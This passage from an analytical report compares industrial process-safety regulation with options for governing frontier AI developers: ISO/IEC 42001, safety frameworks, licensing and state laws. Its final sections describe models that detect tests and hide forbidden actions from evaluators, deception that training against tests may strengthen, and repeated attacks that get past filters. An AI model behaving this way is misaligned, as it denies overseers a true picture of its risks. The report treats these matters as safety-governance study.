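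Seveso III handles this better in principle, because it also counts dangerous substances that a company can reasonably foresee forming if it loses control of a process. But its thresholds would still have been too high to cover a case like AB Specialty. The lower threshold for hydrogen is 5 tonnes, and a few drums of liquid weigh less than that in total, so they couldn't produce enough hydrogen to reach it.

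The agencies have an answer to criticism of their lists. When EPA drew up its list in 1994, it said it lacked the technical information to define reactive substances, since so much depends on conditions at the site. A company also needs to know in advance whether a rule applies to it. And companies outside the standard still have a general legal duty to protect workers from recognised hazards. After the explosion, OSHA proposed a penalty of about $1.6 million, but its citations concerned only the control of ignition sources, because no other specific requirement applied. A general duty lets regulators punish a company after an accident, but it doesn't require a hazard analysis beforehand.

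*Mind the Gap* (Longley, Rantell and Patterson, 2022) proposes that industry fill the gap in regulation with a certifiable ISO standard for process safety. Large customers could then require it of suppliers that no regulator visits, as many already do with ISO 14001. The paper says AB Specialty escaped the rules because its stocks were below the threshold quantities. According to the Board, however, the chemicals were not listed at all, so lowering the thresholds would not have brought the site under the rules.

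The proposal would at least put process safety into a general management standard. The existing standard, ISO 45001, seems insufficient. AB Specialty gained ISO 45001 certification in March 2021, but six months later the Chemical Safety Board still recommended that the company establish a management system addressing process safety.

### When documents replace analysis

A company can also complete all the right forms and learn very little from them. Critics call this paper compliance, and some of the strongest criticism comes from the NRC's own staff. Altman and colleagues found that NRC inspectors had spent too much time on paperwork and too little examining work in progress. One of the NRC's regional administrators said the agency's efforts had produced quality departments with little technical expertise, a lot of bureaucracy and hardly any connection to the work they were supposed to improve.

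The independence of quality staff is one of the advantages of Appendix B over ISO 9001, but it also led many construction managers to conclude that quality was now somebody else's job. On some projects, senior managers did not know what their quality staff were finding, because the information got weaker as it passed through each layer of management.

AB Specialty had the same problem, although it had no process safety rule to comply with. A drum of the waterproofing product exploded there in April 2014, and the company partly blamed the lack of a comprehensive hazard analysis. Six months later it put the product through its standard review, which included a question about whether the product was hazardous. The completed spreadsheet listed no hazards, and neither did another in 2018. Yet the company's own safety data sheet warned that XL 10 could release hydrogen.

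In March 2019 a worker nearly used the wrong chemical because two drums looked alike. The company responded with a written procedure that required two employees to check each container and initial the batch sheet. It trained staff in the procedure on 17 April, 16 days before the explosion. Two sets of initials don't prove that both employees read the small label. The Board considers failure to follow the procedure one possible contributor to the accident, and says that such a procedure should never be the only safeguard. Storing the two liquids in drums of different colours would have been cheap and would not have relied on signatures.

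Defenders of documentation can point to Zimmer. Once workers have buried a pipe in concrete, records may be the only practical evidence of how they welded it. If the records are missing, the owner has to dig up the pipe or persuade the regulator in some other way. Altman and colleagues wanted inspectors to spend more time on finished equipment and on whether the quality programme worked, and less on organisation charts, but they did not recommend dropping the 18 criteria. The NRC had already begun to make this change, but judging by its 2025 notice on commercial-grade dedication, that did not end the problem.

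### Too few inspectors with the right knowledge

Before 1968 the NRC's predecessor did little inspection of nuclear plants under construction. Later its inspectors visited from time to time, until the NRC began to station resident inspectors at the sites. The NRC assigned its limited staff first to operating plants, then to construction and last to design. That order makes sense if the aim is to prevent immediate accidents, since an unfinished reactor can't melt down, but it left little scrutiny for design, which is where Diablo Canyon had its quality problems.

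The inspectors who did visit found many individual faults, but the NRC was slow to connect them. Ten minor findings over two years may together show that nobody is in charge of a project, even if each looks easy to fix. Altman and colleagues also found that the NRC avoided judging whether a utility's managers were capable until a project already needed a massive repair programme.

Inspectors of chemical plants have many more sites to cover. In Britain, which has kept rules based on the Seveso directives, Longley and colleagues say that the regulator lacks the resources to oversee lower-tier sites and those below the thresholds as actively as upper-tier ones. In the United States, EPA's programme covers about 12,000 facilities. If EPA sent a team of three to spend two weeks on each facility's hazard analysis every five years, it would make 2,400 visits a year. Those visits would take 14,400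 person-weeks, or about 360 full-time specialists if each spent 40 weeks a year on visits. Each specialist would need to know enough chemistry to notice what a company had left out of its analysis.

Regulators usually respond by concentrating on the most dangerous sites, which is sensible if they know which sites those are. This approach failed at Texas City, which received only one planned process safety inspection because OSHA used injury rates to choose its targets.

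Another option is to use outside auditors. Altman and colleagues tested independent audits at four nuclear sites and recommended one about every two years at every plant under construction. The NRC would set rules for the auditors' independence and what they had to cover, and would review their work. This is stricter than ordinary certification. But the NRC's staff did not want auditors to replace inspectors, because only the NRC has the legal power to make a utility fix what an auditor finds.

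Audits add expertise only if the scheme requires auditors to have it. Drawing on their experience in the chemical and pharmaceutical industries, Longley and colleagues say that ISO 45001 auditors tend not to be process safety specialists and do not examine the subject in depth. Such an auditor could have visited AB Specialty every year and read the two spreadsheets without looking any further.

### Missing rules and badly managed ones

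The table sorts the main cases by whether a hazard-specific rule applied.

| Case | Did a hazard-specific rule apply? | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Marble Hill, South Texas and Zimmer | Yes, Appendix B | Inexperienced companies took on roles they could not manage |
| Diablo Canyon | Yes, Appendix B | Managers lost control of the design during many changes |
| Texas City | Yes, OSHA's standard, but it did not require a review of cuts in staff or budgets | Managers did not act on known faults |
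| MGPI Processing | No, because the chlorine formed by accident | Acid went into the wrong tank |
| AB Specialty | No, because the chemicals were not listed | The company did not analyse a hazard it knew about |

At the nuclear sites, and for the most part at Texas City, the rules existed but managers did not carry them out. More detailed rules would probably have done little there, because managers who ignore 18 criteria are likely to ignore additional ones. Altman and colleagues also found that stricter engineering criteria would not have helped.

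AB Specialty belongs partly in both groups. No rule required the company to analyse the reaction, but it had known since 2014 that its product could give off hydrogen and that its hazard analysis was inadequate. If OSHA's standard had applied, a qualified team would have had to study the process, and inspectors would have had a requirement to check before the fatal accident. A better outcome would have been likely but not certain, since BP also had an active hazard analysis programme at Texas City. A general management system might have made AB Specialty follow up its 2014 findings, but would not necessarily have brought in anyone who knew what to look for.

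These cases all went badly enough for someone to investigate. They leave out the accidents that hazard analysis prevented, and they can't show which kind of failure is more common. But researchers could measure what share of serious chemical accidents happen at facilities the rules don't cover, by matching the accidents reported to the Board since 2020 with EPA's register of covered facilities. If most happened at uncovered sites, extending the list would deserve priority, but if most happened at covered ones, the money would probably be better spent on inspectors who understand the chemistry.

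## Three views on combining the layers for frontier AI developers

Frontier AI developers already have a version of both layers. Several are certified to ISO/IEC 42001, the general management standard for AI. The largest have also written frontier safety frameworks, which list severe risks, the capability levels that trigger action, and the safeguards the company will then use. The frameworks address particular hazards, as Appendix B and Seveso III do, but companies first adopted them voluntarily. Researchers disagree about whether to build on established standards, start from the hazards, or legally require each developer to manage its risks using its own documented methods.

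### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023, with the same ten-clause structure as ISO 9001. Nexurion's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023*, a vendor's guide, counts 38 controls in the standard's annex, under nine objectives. A company using the standard declares which controls apply to it, and auditors then sample evidence that it operates them. The think tank CEPA summarises the main duties as assigning responsibility, assessing risks, documenting decisions, monitoring performance and responding to problems.

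ISO 42001 is for any organisation that provides, develops or uses AI, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Governance and ISO 42001 FAQs*. A bank that answers mortgage questions with a chatbot can therefore hold the same certificate as the company that trained the underlying model.

Like ISO's other management standards, ISO/IEC 42001 leaves the limits to the company, which must set its own criteria for which AI risks are acceptable. Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* says the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls". One developer might refuse to release any model that could help a trained biologist make a dangerous virus, while another might withhold a model only if it could help a complete beginner do so. Both can conform, provided each applies its own criteria and keeps records.

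In their review of open problems, Ziosi and colleagues say that existing AI standards, including ISO/IEC 42001, mainly address narrow systems built for one task, and that committees largely developed them before general-purpose models emerged.

### Who is certified, and for what

A certificate covers the management system within a scope that the company defines, and most scopes that frontier developers have announced are lists of products. Google's certificate, which Manfra (2024) announced in December 2024, covers Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app. Microsoft's covers Security Copilot and Azure AI Foundry Models, which include OpenAI models sold through Azure (Enterprise AI World, *Microsoft’s Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot Achieve ISO/IEC 42001 Certification*). IBM's covers the management system for one family of language models (Gauthier and Leist,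 *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001*).

In January 2025, Anthropic announced that the certification body Schellman had certified its AI management system (Anthropic, 2025). Anthropic lists the certificate in a support article about its commercial products, such as Claude for Work and its API.

It is unclear whether OpenAI is certified to ISO/IEC 42001. CEPA includes it among the certified companies, but OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), updated on 28 July, does not list the standard among its audit frameworks. OpenAI's *Trust Portal* lists four other ISO certificates, all for information security or privacy. OpenAI may have gained the certificate since July, or CEPA may be mistaken.

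Product scopes suit corporate customers, who want to know about the service they are buying. They are less suited to catastrophic risk, because a developer can have a dangerous model months before it has a product. During that time, the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) could be stolen, and the developer's own staff may already be using the model to write code. An auditor who examines only the customer-facing service might never ask about that model.

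CEPA also notes that a certificate does not guarantee that Anthropic's Claude can't be misused. Anthropic lists "rigorous testing and monitoring" among the elements that its certification validates, but an auditor can confirm that a company tests its models without knowing whether the tests would detect a dangerous capability. The auditing is also new. ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42006, their requirements for bodies that certify to the standard, in 2025, and the UK's accreditation service accredited its first such certifier in January 2026.

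### What a frontier safety framework adds

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025) examines the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta as they stood that year. All five start from a short list of possible catastrophes, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or carry out a major cyberattack, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 has no such list.

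For each risk, the framework sets one or more capability thresholds, and the company tests its models against them. Anthropic's 2025 framework linked each threshold to a set of security measures and a set of restrictions on use. Meta's linked its thresholds to three options: stopping development, withholding release, or releasing the model. Microsoft first looked for early signs of a dangerous capability and tested in more depth only if it found them.

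The frameworks also assign responsibility for decisions. At Anthropic, a Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive made the final judgement on whether some measures were sufficient, and shared their plans with the board. OpenAI gave a similar role to an internal Safety Advisory Group, with a board committee overseeing it.

This is much more specific than a general standard, but the company still sets the limits. The State of AI, an online outlet, complained that OpenAI had written the framework for its Astra model, set the threshold and run the evaluations itself. The UK AI Security Institute has since published tests that support the model's "Critical" rating for cyber risk. The tests help show that OpenAI applied its threshold correctly, but not that it set the threshold at the right level.

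### Starting from established standards

Ziosi and colleagues, a group of 23 from universities, standards organisations and AI safety groups, want future standards for frontier AI to combine the structure of established risk management with the specific content of the frameworks. They leave out ISO/IEC 42001 because it covers how a company runs its processes in general, and compare the frameworks mainly with ISO 31000, its AI version ISO/IEC 23894, and Guide 51. The table summarises their findings on the standards and the frameworks.

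| Subject | Mostly found in the frameworks | Mostly found in the standards |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Testing by outsiders, and sometimes channels for reporting serious incidents | Enough resources for the people responsible, and a split between managing risk and overseeing it |
| Finding risks | A short list of catastrophic risks | A systematic search that also considers the limits of current knowledge |
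| Setting limits | Capability thresholds linked to decisions | Limits expressed through likelihood and consequences |
| Analysing risks | Early tests that trigger deeper ones | Several methods, with results turned into an estimate of risk |
| Safeguards | Misuse filters and staged release | A justified plan for applying them, and a check on the risk that remains |

The frameworks' most serious omission is probably the link between capability and risk. A hard biology test measures a model's knowledge of biology, but not how likely anyone is to use the model in an attack or how many people would die. Aviation authorities, by contrast, set a limit of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying. Without a similar measure of risk, nobody can tell whether a company's "high" threshold for biology represents more or less danger than its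 "high" threshold for cyberattacks.

The frameworks' rules for choosing risks can also leave gaps. OpenAI's 2025 framework covered a risk only if it was plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. Requiring a risk to be measurable is practical, because a threshold needs a test. But it could exclude a real danger because nobody yet knows how to test for it, much as OSHA's list did not cover the reaction at AB Specialty.

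Whether a risk is "net new" depends on what the company compares the model with. OpenAI explicitly measured marginal risk, the risk a model adds to some baseline, and Microsoft appeared to do the same. Ziosi and colleagues say that companies should define the baseline. If the baseline is whatever models are already on the market, five releases in a row could each add an acceptable 10% and together raise the risk by 61% (1.1^5 ≈ 1.61). The propane plant had the same problem when its operators opened the steam valve a little further each year.

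Supporters of this approach can point to the nuclear construction projects of the 1980s, where poor management did more damage than a lack of technical criteria. An established standard requires a company to assign responsibility, explain its limits and review its own system. It also gives developers in different countries a shared vocabulary, which the companies' own frameworks lack.

However, standards change slowly. ISO reviews its standards every five years, and some IEC standards can go twelve years without a review. A test of biological knowledge can become useless within months if new models all get full marks. One solution would be to put lasting duties, such as justifying every threshold, in the standard and the tests in a supplement that experts can revise several times a year. ISO 19443 uses a similar split for nuclear suppliers, although it is revised far less often.

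Another limitation, shared with EPRI's study of Appendix B and ISO 9001, is that the comparison shows what the documents contain, not what the companies do. Ziosi and colleagues acknowledge that developers may do some of the missing analysis internally without publishing it.

### Starting from the hazards

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) also draws on established standards, and Campos contributed to the comparison by Ziosi and colleagues. But it has a different starting point. It proposes that someone first decide how much risk of a particular harm is tolerable, then work out what capabilities and safeguards are compatible with that limit.

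Their method has four main steps:

1. Set a risk tolerance, preferably as a probability and severity per year.
2. Build a risk model, a step-by-step account of how the AI model could lead to the harm, with an estimated probability for each step.
3. Use the risk model to set pairs of thresholds. One threshold in each pair measures danger, usually through the model's capabilities, and the other measures how well the safeguards work.
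4. Test both regularly during training and after release. If a model crosses the danger threshold and the safeguards fall short of theirs, put development on hold.

Campos and colleagues give a fictional example of a capability level paired with a required level of safeguards. If a model scores 60% on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, the developer must maintain a certain level of security to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1%. Any two of the three quantities (risk tolerance, capability and safeguards) determine the third.

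Some invented numbers for biological risk illustrate how this works. Suppose two groups a year try to make and release a dangerous virus, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success without the model and a 1 in 500 chance with its help. If both groups get help, the yearly chance of an attack is about 0.4% (2 × 1/500). If the regulator tolerates 0.1%, the safeguards have to deny help to about 79% of such groups, since 2 × (0.79/10,000 + 0.21/500) ≈ 0.1%. If the regulator tolerated only 0.05%, the safeguards would have to deny help to about 92%.

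A developer can check whether it meets a target like 79% by hiring people to try to get past the safeguards. But the target depends on estimates that are very hard to make. If a helped group's chance of success is really 1 in 100, the safeguards have to stop 96% of groups instead of 79%. Campos and colleagues concede that quantifying how capabilities translate into risk is still difficult, and they suggest structured surveys of experts, based as far as possible on measurements. Other biologists can examine and dispute even a poor estimate, which they can't do with a threshold that has no stated reason.

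Under the method Campos and colleagues propose, developers would work from a list of known hazards and also use open-ended red teaming, in which internal and external testers look for dangers that nobody has predicted. Developers would do most of the other work before the final training run, partly because strong security takes a long time to build and partly because commercial pressure is greatest just before a release.

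They also say that capability tests will stop being enough once a model can cause serious harm by itself. The developer would then need positive evidence that the model won't do so. In early 2025 no technique gave strong evidence of this for large language models. If that doesn't change, a developer applying the method strictly would have to stop at some level of capability, because it would have no safeguard to pair with that level.

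#### Who sets the tolerance

Campos and colleagues think regulators should set the tolerance through a democratic process, as they do in aviation. Until that happens, they ask developers to publish their own and to consult the public. One of their illustrative tolerances is at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. That would be extremely lax by aviation standards, and a developer setting its own tolerance could choose a similar number.

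Advocates of licensing would go further and have a public authority decide whether a company may proceed. Campos and colleagues don't propose this, but a licensing authority could use their thresholds to make that decision. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues, discusses licences for frontier models alongside milder options, such as giving a supervisory authority enforcement powers.

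The argument for a licence is that some mistakes can't be corrected afterwards. If a developer publishes a model's weights and then discovers that the model can help make a virus, it can't delete every copy, and a fine would not undo the release. A licence also puts the burden of proof on the developer before anyone is hurt, as it does on the owner of a new reactor. The usual objection is that officials may not know enough to judge the evidence, and that they would delay many useful models to stop a dangerous one.

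### Requiring developers to manage their own risks

Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, argue for management-based regulation of AI. Coglianese helped develop the general theory of this kind of regulation, which recommends it when results are hard to measure and companies differ or change quickly. Coglianese and Crum argue that AI fits this description. Its uses include cancer screening, self-driving cars, social media recommendations and chatbots, and all of these keep changing.

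Fixed rules can miss the harm they are aimed at. For instance, a ban on using race as a variable won't end discrimination if the model can infer race from postcodes. The ban may even prevent developers from checking for discrimination. A general-purpose model is even harder to regulate with a fixed test because it has no single purpose. Car brakes have to stop the car whether or not they contain AI, but there is no equivalent test for a system that writes poems, software and legal advice.

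Under this proposal, the law would require each company to document what its AI is for, identify how it could fail or cause harm, adopt procedures to prevent this, and keep checking the results. The law could require particular practices, including red teaming, without specifying what every company must find or fix. Regulators would have access to the records, and outside auditors could examine the plans.

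Coglianese and Crum apply the idea to a fatal 2018 crash in Arizona. A self-driving test car detected a woman crossing a dark street 5.6 seconds before hitting her, but couldn't determine what she was. They suggest that an outside reviewer of the company's safety plan might have asked for more testing at night. This is plausible, although the need for such testing is easier to see after the accident.

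They accept that the law can prescribe the response to a well-understood hazard, for example by requiring a chatbot to give details of a crisis line to someone who asks about self-harm. They object mainly to relying on fixed rules for dangers that keep changing.

As evidence, Coglianese and Crum cite the state laws on toxic chemicals that Bennear studied and a fall in foodborne illness after the US required safety plans from juice producers. Neither case involved a company whose product might be dangerous in ways that its own experts didn't understand. They also warn that companies may produce plans "pro forma", so somebody has to audit them, and the auditor needs information about how the company trained and operates the model.

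Their argument is about AI in general, and part of it is weaker for frontier developers. Only a few companies train the most capable models, and they worry about many of the same catastrophes. A regulator could study each one closely, which it couldn't do with every company that uses AI to sort job applications. The argument about speed still applies, since a rule based on last year's models may be useless for this year's.

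Coglianese and Crum would also impose stricter duties on general-purpose models than on simple tools, and still stricter duties on types of model that have caused trouble before. These duties could include more frequent monitoring, more disclosure, or even regulator approval of the company's plan, which would bring management-based regulation close to licensing. **The main remaining disagreement is over who decides how much risk is acceptable.** Under ISO/IEC 42001, the company decides. Campos and colleagues would ideally have a regulator decide, while Coglianese and Crum would let the company propose an answer and have others challenge it.

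### Where current law fits

According to *Regulatory Markets* (2023), nearly all Western AI regulation so far, whether compulsory or voluntary, is management-based. Coglianese and Crum also describe the central duties in the EU's AI Act as management-based. The Act requires "a continuous iterative process" of risk management for high-risk systems, but it also contains fixed prohibitions, such as a ban on social scoring by governments.

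Those duties are aimed at uses such as hiring. For frontier models, the main instruments are three state laws and the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The last column of the table is inferred from what each instrument requires developers to do.

| Instrument | Main duties | Closest arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a framework and follow it; report critical safety incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | Management-based, for catastrophic risks defined in the law |
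| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Management-based |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Similar to California's, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | Management-based, with compulsory outside checks |
| Safety and security chapter of the EU code | Assess named risks, decide what is acceptable, apply safeguards, and report on each model to the EU's AI Office | Management-based, with more hazard-specific content |

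SB 53 legally requires the framework, which was previously a voluntary promise. The law defines catastrophic risk partly by scale (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident) and partly by cause, such as expert-level help in making a biological weapon. But developers choose the thresholds for dangerous capabilities and the safeguards that apply when a model reaches them. The framework must also describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards. A company could mention its ISO/IEC 42001 management system there, but the certificate would not replace the framework.

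The New York and Illinois laws follow much the same pattern. New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and a first violation can cost up to $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Such a fine may be small compared with the cost of delaying a major model, so the law probably depends more on companies' wish to avoid the publicity of a violation. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, says Illinois's law is the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

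The EU code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they meet binding duties in the AI Act. It names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over the model; and harmful manipulation of people. Signatories describe their assessment and safeguards in a report for the AI Office. This report resembles the safety report under Seveso III, and neither the code nor the directive sets a numerical limit on tolerable risk.

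None of the four requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model, and none is based on a general standard with a frontier supplement. Europe may come closest to the latter, but for other kinds of AI. CEPA reports that the European standards bodies published a quality management standard in July 2026 for providers of high-risk systems. Once the Commission formally recognises it, companies that follow it can presume they comply with the corresponding parts of the Act.

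### A model crosses a biological threshold

Suppose a developer plans to release a model in three weeks. In final tests, people with basic laboratory training use the model to plan the production of a dangerous virus, and they get far enough that the model crosses the threshold in the developer's framework. The framework requires such a model to have filters that block this kind of help and security strong enough to stop a well-funded criminal group from stealing it. The filters are nearly ready, but the security work will take four months.

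**Under ISO/IEC 42001 alone**, the developer has to assess the new risk, choose a response, assign someone to carry it out and record the decision. Whether it must delay the release depends on its own criteria. If those criteria allow managers to accept a severe risk when filters are in place, the managers can approve the release on schedule. The developer doesn't have to tell anyone outside the company. At the next yearly audit, the auditor may pick this decision from the files and check that the right people made it. The auditor would have grounds to object if the managers had ignored their own criteria, but not if the criteria were too weak. If the certificate covers only products already on sale, the auditor might not look at the decision.

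**Under the frontier safety framework**, the test result triggers the safeguards. The managers named in the framework review the evidence and should hold the model back until the security work is finished. They may order more tests first, in case the result was a fluke. This approach is weak because the company can change the framework. Its managers might decide that the threshold was too cautious, or that a rival's model already gives similar help, and rewrite the rule before the release date.

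SB 53 makes this harder but doesn't prevent it. A large developer in California must follow its published framework, so releasing the model in breach of that framework would violate the law. If the developer materially changes the framework, it has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Journalists, customers and rival companies would then see that it had relaxed its biological threshold around the time of a release. In Illinois, from 2028, an independent auditor would also check whether the company had done what it said it would.

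**A licensing rule** might require developers to show that the yearly chance of a successful biological attack stays below 0.1%, as in the calculation above. Suppose a developer sends the regulator its test results, its risk model and the evidence that its filters work. The regulator's biologists think the developer has underestimated how much the model helps, and they raise the share of groups that the filters must stop from 79% to 96%. Testers hired by the regulator find that the filters stop only 90%. The developer must improve them and finish the security work before it can release the model, even if its managers want to release it sooner. The regulator could also grant a narrower licence, such as one for use by a few vetted hospitals.

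A licence that applied only to releases would still leave a large gap, because the model exists before it is released. During the four months of security work, the weights would be on servers that are too easy to break into by the standards of the developer's own framework. The licence would also have to cover training and storage, just as a power company needs permission before it loads fuel into a reactor, not only before it sells electricity. The developer would then have to apply before it knew exactly what the model could do, and the regulator would have to judge the security plan using a forecast of the model's capabilities.

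## Does the industrial pattern fit frontier AI?

The licence in the virus example would work only if somebody could estimate the risk, test the filters and see what the developer was doing. Regulators can do these things reasonably well for reactors and chemical plants, but critics doubt that anyone can for frontier AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Critics of such comparisons object that AI is software, changes faster, comes mostly from private companies and is harder to monitor. Hatz replies that a comparison can help even where the two fields differ, because it can show why a nuclear policy would fail for AI. This is a good reason to study the nuclear industry, but anyone who wants to copy its rules still has to check whether each one would work for AI.

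### Can anyone list the hazards and set thresholds?

Chlorine is easy to regulate by quantity because a larger stock can do more harm and is easy to weigh. Frontier AI developers use capability thresholds instead. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues object in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) that capabilities are sources of risk, not risks themselves.

Under Seveso III, the 10-tonne threshold for chlorine determines which companies have to work out how likely a release is and how many people it would hurt. The threshold itself doesn't express either. Capability thresholds could serve the same purpose, and they would only need to be roughly right to do so. But developers also use them to decide whether a risk is acceptable. In their review of open problems, Ziosi and colleagues contrast this with industries that express the limit on acceptable risk as a probability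 of harm.

Behrens and Özcan compared nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* and found that public authorities usually set the risk limit and companies have to prove that they meet it. They give the US nuclear limits as a yearly chance per reactor of 1 in 10,000 for core damage and 1 in a million for a large radioactive release. A hundred reactors that only just met the first limit would have one core damage accident per century on average. In Britain, according to Ziosi and colleagues, a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between the two, the operator has to keep reducing the risk until the cost of a further reduction would be disproportionate to its benefit.

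Chemical regulators manage without such a number, so its absence doesn't rule out the industrial pattern for AI. However, a chemical inspector can check a relief valve or a pipe wall against an established engineering code, and AI has few such codes.

Comparing an AI model with a numerical limit requires a risk model of the kind that Campos and colleagues propose. Nuclear engineers build theirs with fault trees, which work backwards from an accident to the failures that could cause it, and event trees, which work forwards from one failure to its possible results. They can take many of the probabilities from decades of records on pumps and valves. AI developers have no such records for a virus attack, so they have to rely on test scores and experts' estimates.

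These estimates can be badly wrong if the steps depend on one another. Suppose an attacker has to succeed at four steps, each with a 1 in 10 chance. If the steps are independent, the chance of a successful attack is 1 in 10,000. But a model that helps an attacker complete the first step will probably help with the others too. If each later step then has a 1 in 2 chance, the overall chance is 1 in 80 (1/10 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2), which is 125 times as high. Touzet and colleagues report that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook these dependencies.

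Capabilities are also harder to measure than the contents of a tank. Evaluators may test a model with fewer attempts, less computing power or poorer tools than its users will have a year later. The EU code calls for a safety margin to cover this difference, but Ziosi and colleagues found that developers often leave it out. They also found that developers seldom explain how to combine several risks, so most frameworks have nothing like Seveso's addition rule.

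#### Finding hazards that are not on the list

The list of hazards may be incomplete, as OSHA's was for AB Specialty. Developers' frameworks mention workshops and discussions with experts but don't describe a systematic search, according to Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*. STPA, or Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, is a method from industries such as aviation and car manufacturing. It looks for dangers in the way people, software and procedures control one another, as well as in parts that break. It has four stages:

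1. List the losses to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them.
2. Draw a diagram of who or what controls each process, and what feedback they receive.
3. For each control action, ask whether it would be dangerous if it didn't happen, happened when it shouldn't, came at the wrong time, or lasted too long or too short a time.
4. Work out what could cause each of these dangerous situations.

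Suppose a developer's filter flags suspicious questions about viruses, and an employee then suspends the account. An ordinary test would measure what share of such questions the filter flags. With STPA, the team would also have to consider what happens if a flag arrives on a Saturday, when nobody reads the queue, or if a default setting ends the suspension after a week.

Mylius applied the method to one published scenario and concluded that it can find causes that a less structured analysis may miss, but one example can't show how often it would do so. Mylius also describes a Google pilot on keeping services running, which provides some encouraging evidence. Two engineers worked on it part-time for five months and found several defects. Google estimates that knowing about these defects earlier would probably have allowed it to prevent at least four major incidents, though none of these were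 catastrophes.

A fairly cheap experiment could show whether risk models are ready for use in law. Several teams would separately estimate the same risk from the same test results. If their estimates differed by a factor of three, a regulator could allow a margin for that. If they differed by a factor of 1,000, a numerical limit would mean little, because a developer could hire the team with the lowest estimates.

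### Does AI change too fast?

Reactors change slowly, while a new AI model can make a risk estimate obsolete within months, so AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025), a guest essay, advises against taking nuclear power as a model. It recommends finance instead, because it moves quickly. A bank makes one person responsible for tracking each type of risk, and these people meet regularly as a committee. A developer could likewise appoint one person for cyberattacks and another for biological weapons. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), by contrast, argues that civilian nuclear power is the most direct parallel to frontier AI.

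Each side has identified a real similarity. Finance resembles AI in its speed, but its methods depend on frequent feedback. A bank that estimates its worst likely daily loss can compare the estimate with the actual result about 250 times a year. A developer that estimates the yearly chance of a virus attack learns almost nothing from a year without one, for the same reason that a clean safety record reveals little about a refinery's risk. In this respect AI is closer to nuclear power. Finance's record is also mixed. After the 2008 crisis, critics said that supervisors had examined each bank closely but neglected how trouble at one could spread to others.

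The history of nuclear construction gives some support to AI Frontiers, since managers at Diablo Canyon lost control of the design as it went through many changes. AI developers change their products much more often than reactor builders do, so their records could become outdated even sooner.

The chemical industry's management of change reviews suit rapid change much better than reviews at fixed intervals. A developer that produced a new model every four months would build 15 between two of OSHA's five-yearly revalidations. A rule for AI could therefore keep the requirement to review each change and drop the five-year interval. It would have to define a change broadly, since a model can become more dangerous when its developer connects it to a new tool or gives it more time to work on each answer. It would also need an exception for trivial updates, like OSHA's for replacements in kind,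 or reviewers would have too many changes to examine any of them properly.

Developers could find out how often they need a full review by retesting each model every month with the newest tools and recording when it first crosses a threshold it didn't cross in its original assessment. If this usually takes two years, a yearly review is probably enough, but if it takes six weeks, even a quarterly review would be too late.

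### Attackers, and models that recognise a test

Engineers who calculate the chance of an accident usually treat failures as random, but a saboteur might wait until the backup pump is under repair. Attackers can also keep trying. If a filter blocks 99% of attempts and the attempts are independent, someone who tries 500 times has about a 99% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.99^500). In a public competition that Ziosi and colleagues cite, participants produced more than 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven companies.

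A filter's success rate per attempt is therefore a poor measure of safety. The virus example used the share of groups that the safeguards stop, which is a better measure because it counts a group that gets through on its 500th attempt as a failure.

Dangerous industries have experience with attackers. RAND studied seven US security regimes, including those for the nuclear, chemical and health care industries, to find lessons for AI security. The NRC describes the kind of attack that a nuclear plant must be able to repel and tests the plant's guards with mock attacks. A developer could likewise be required to show that its safeguards hold against a defined opponent, such as a trained biologist with a month to work. AI Frontiers suggests borrowing from a cybersecurity method called FAIR, which assesses the attacker and the defences separately.

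But safety and security have mostly been separate fields with separate methods (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). That separation works fairly well at a reactor, where one team guards the site and another maintains the pumps. It would work less well for an AI model, because the same filter has to stop both a student's careless question and a terrorist's disguised one.

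**Testing is harder for AI models than for industrial equipment.** A relief valve opens at the same pressure whether or not a technician is watching, but a model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. Suppose a model would take a forbidden action in 1 of every 100 real tasks, but detects 90% of tests and avoids the action in those. In 1,000 tests, evaluators would expect to see one failure instead of ten. If the next model detects 99% of tests, they will probably see none, and it will look safer even if it behaves the same in real tasks.

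MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, an essay by a former ExxonMobil engineer, applies the refinery distinction between evident and hidden failures to AI. Operators soon notice an evident failure, such as a large leak, but they discover a hidden one, such as an emergency valve stuck open, only through a test or in an emergency. If a developer trains a model until it passes a test for deception, the training may reward better deception as well as honesty. The engineer fears that developers will turn evident failures into hidden ones this way.

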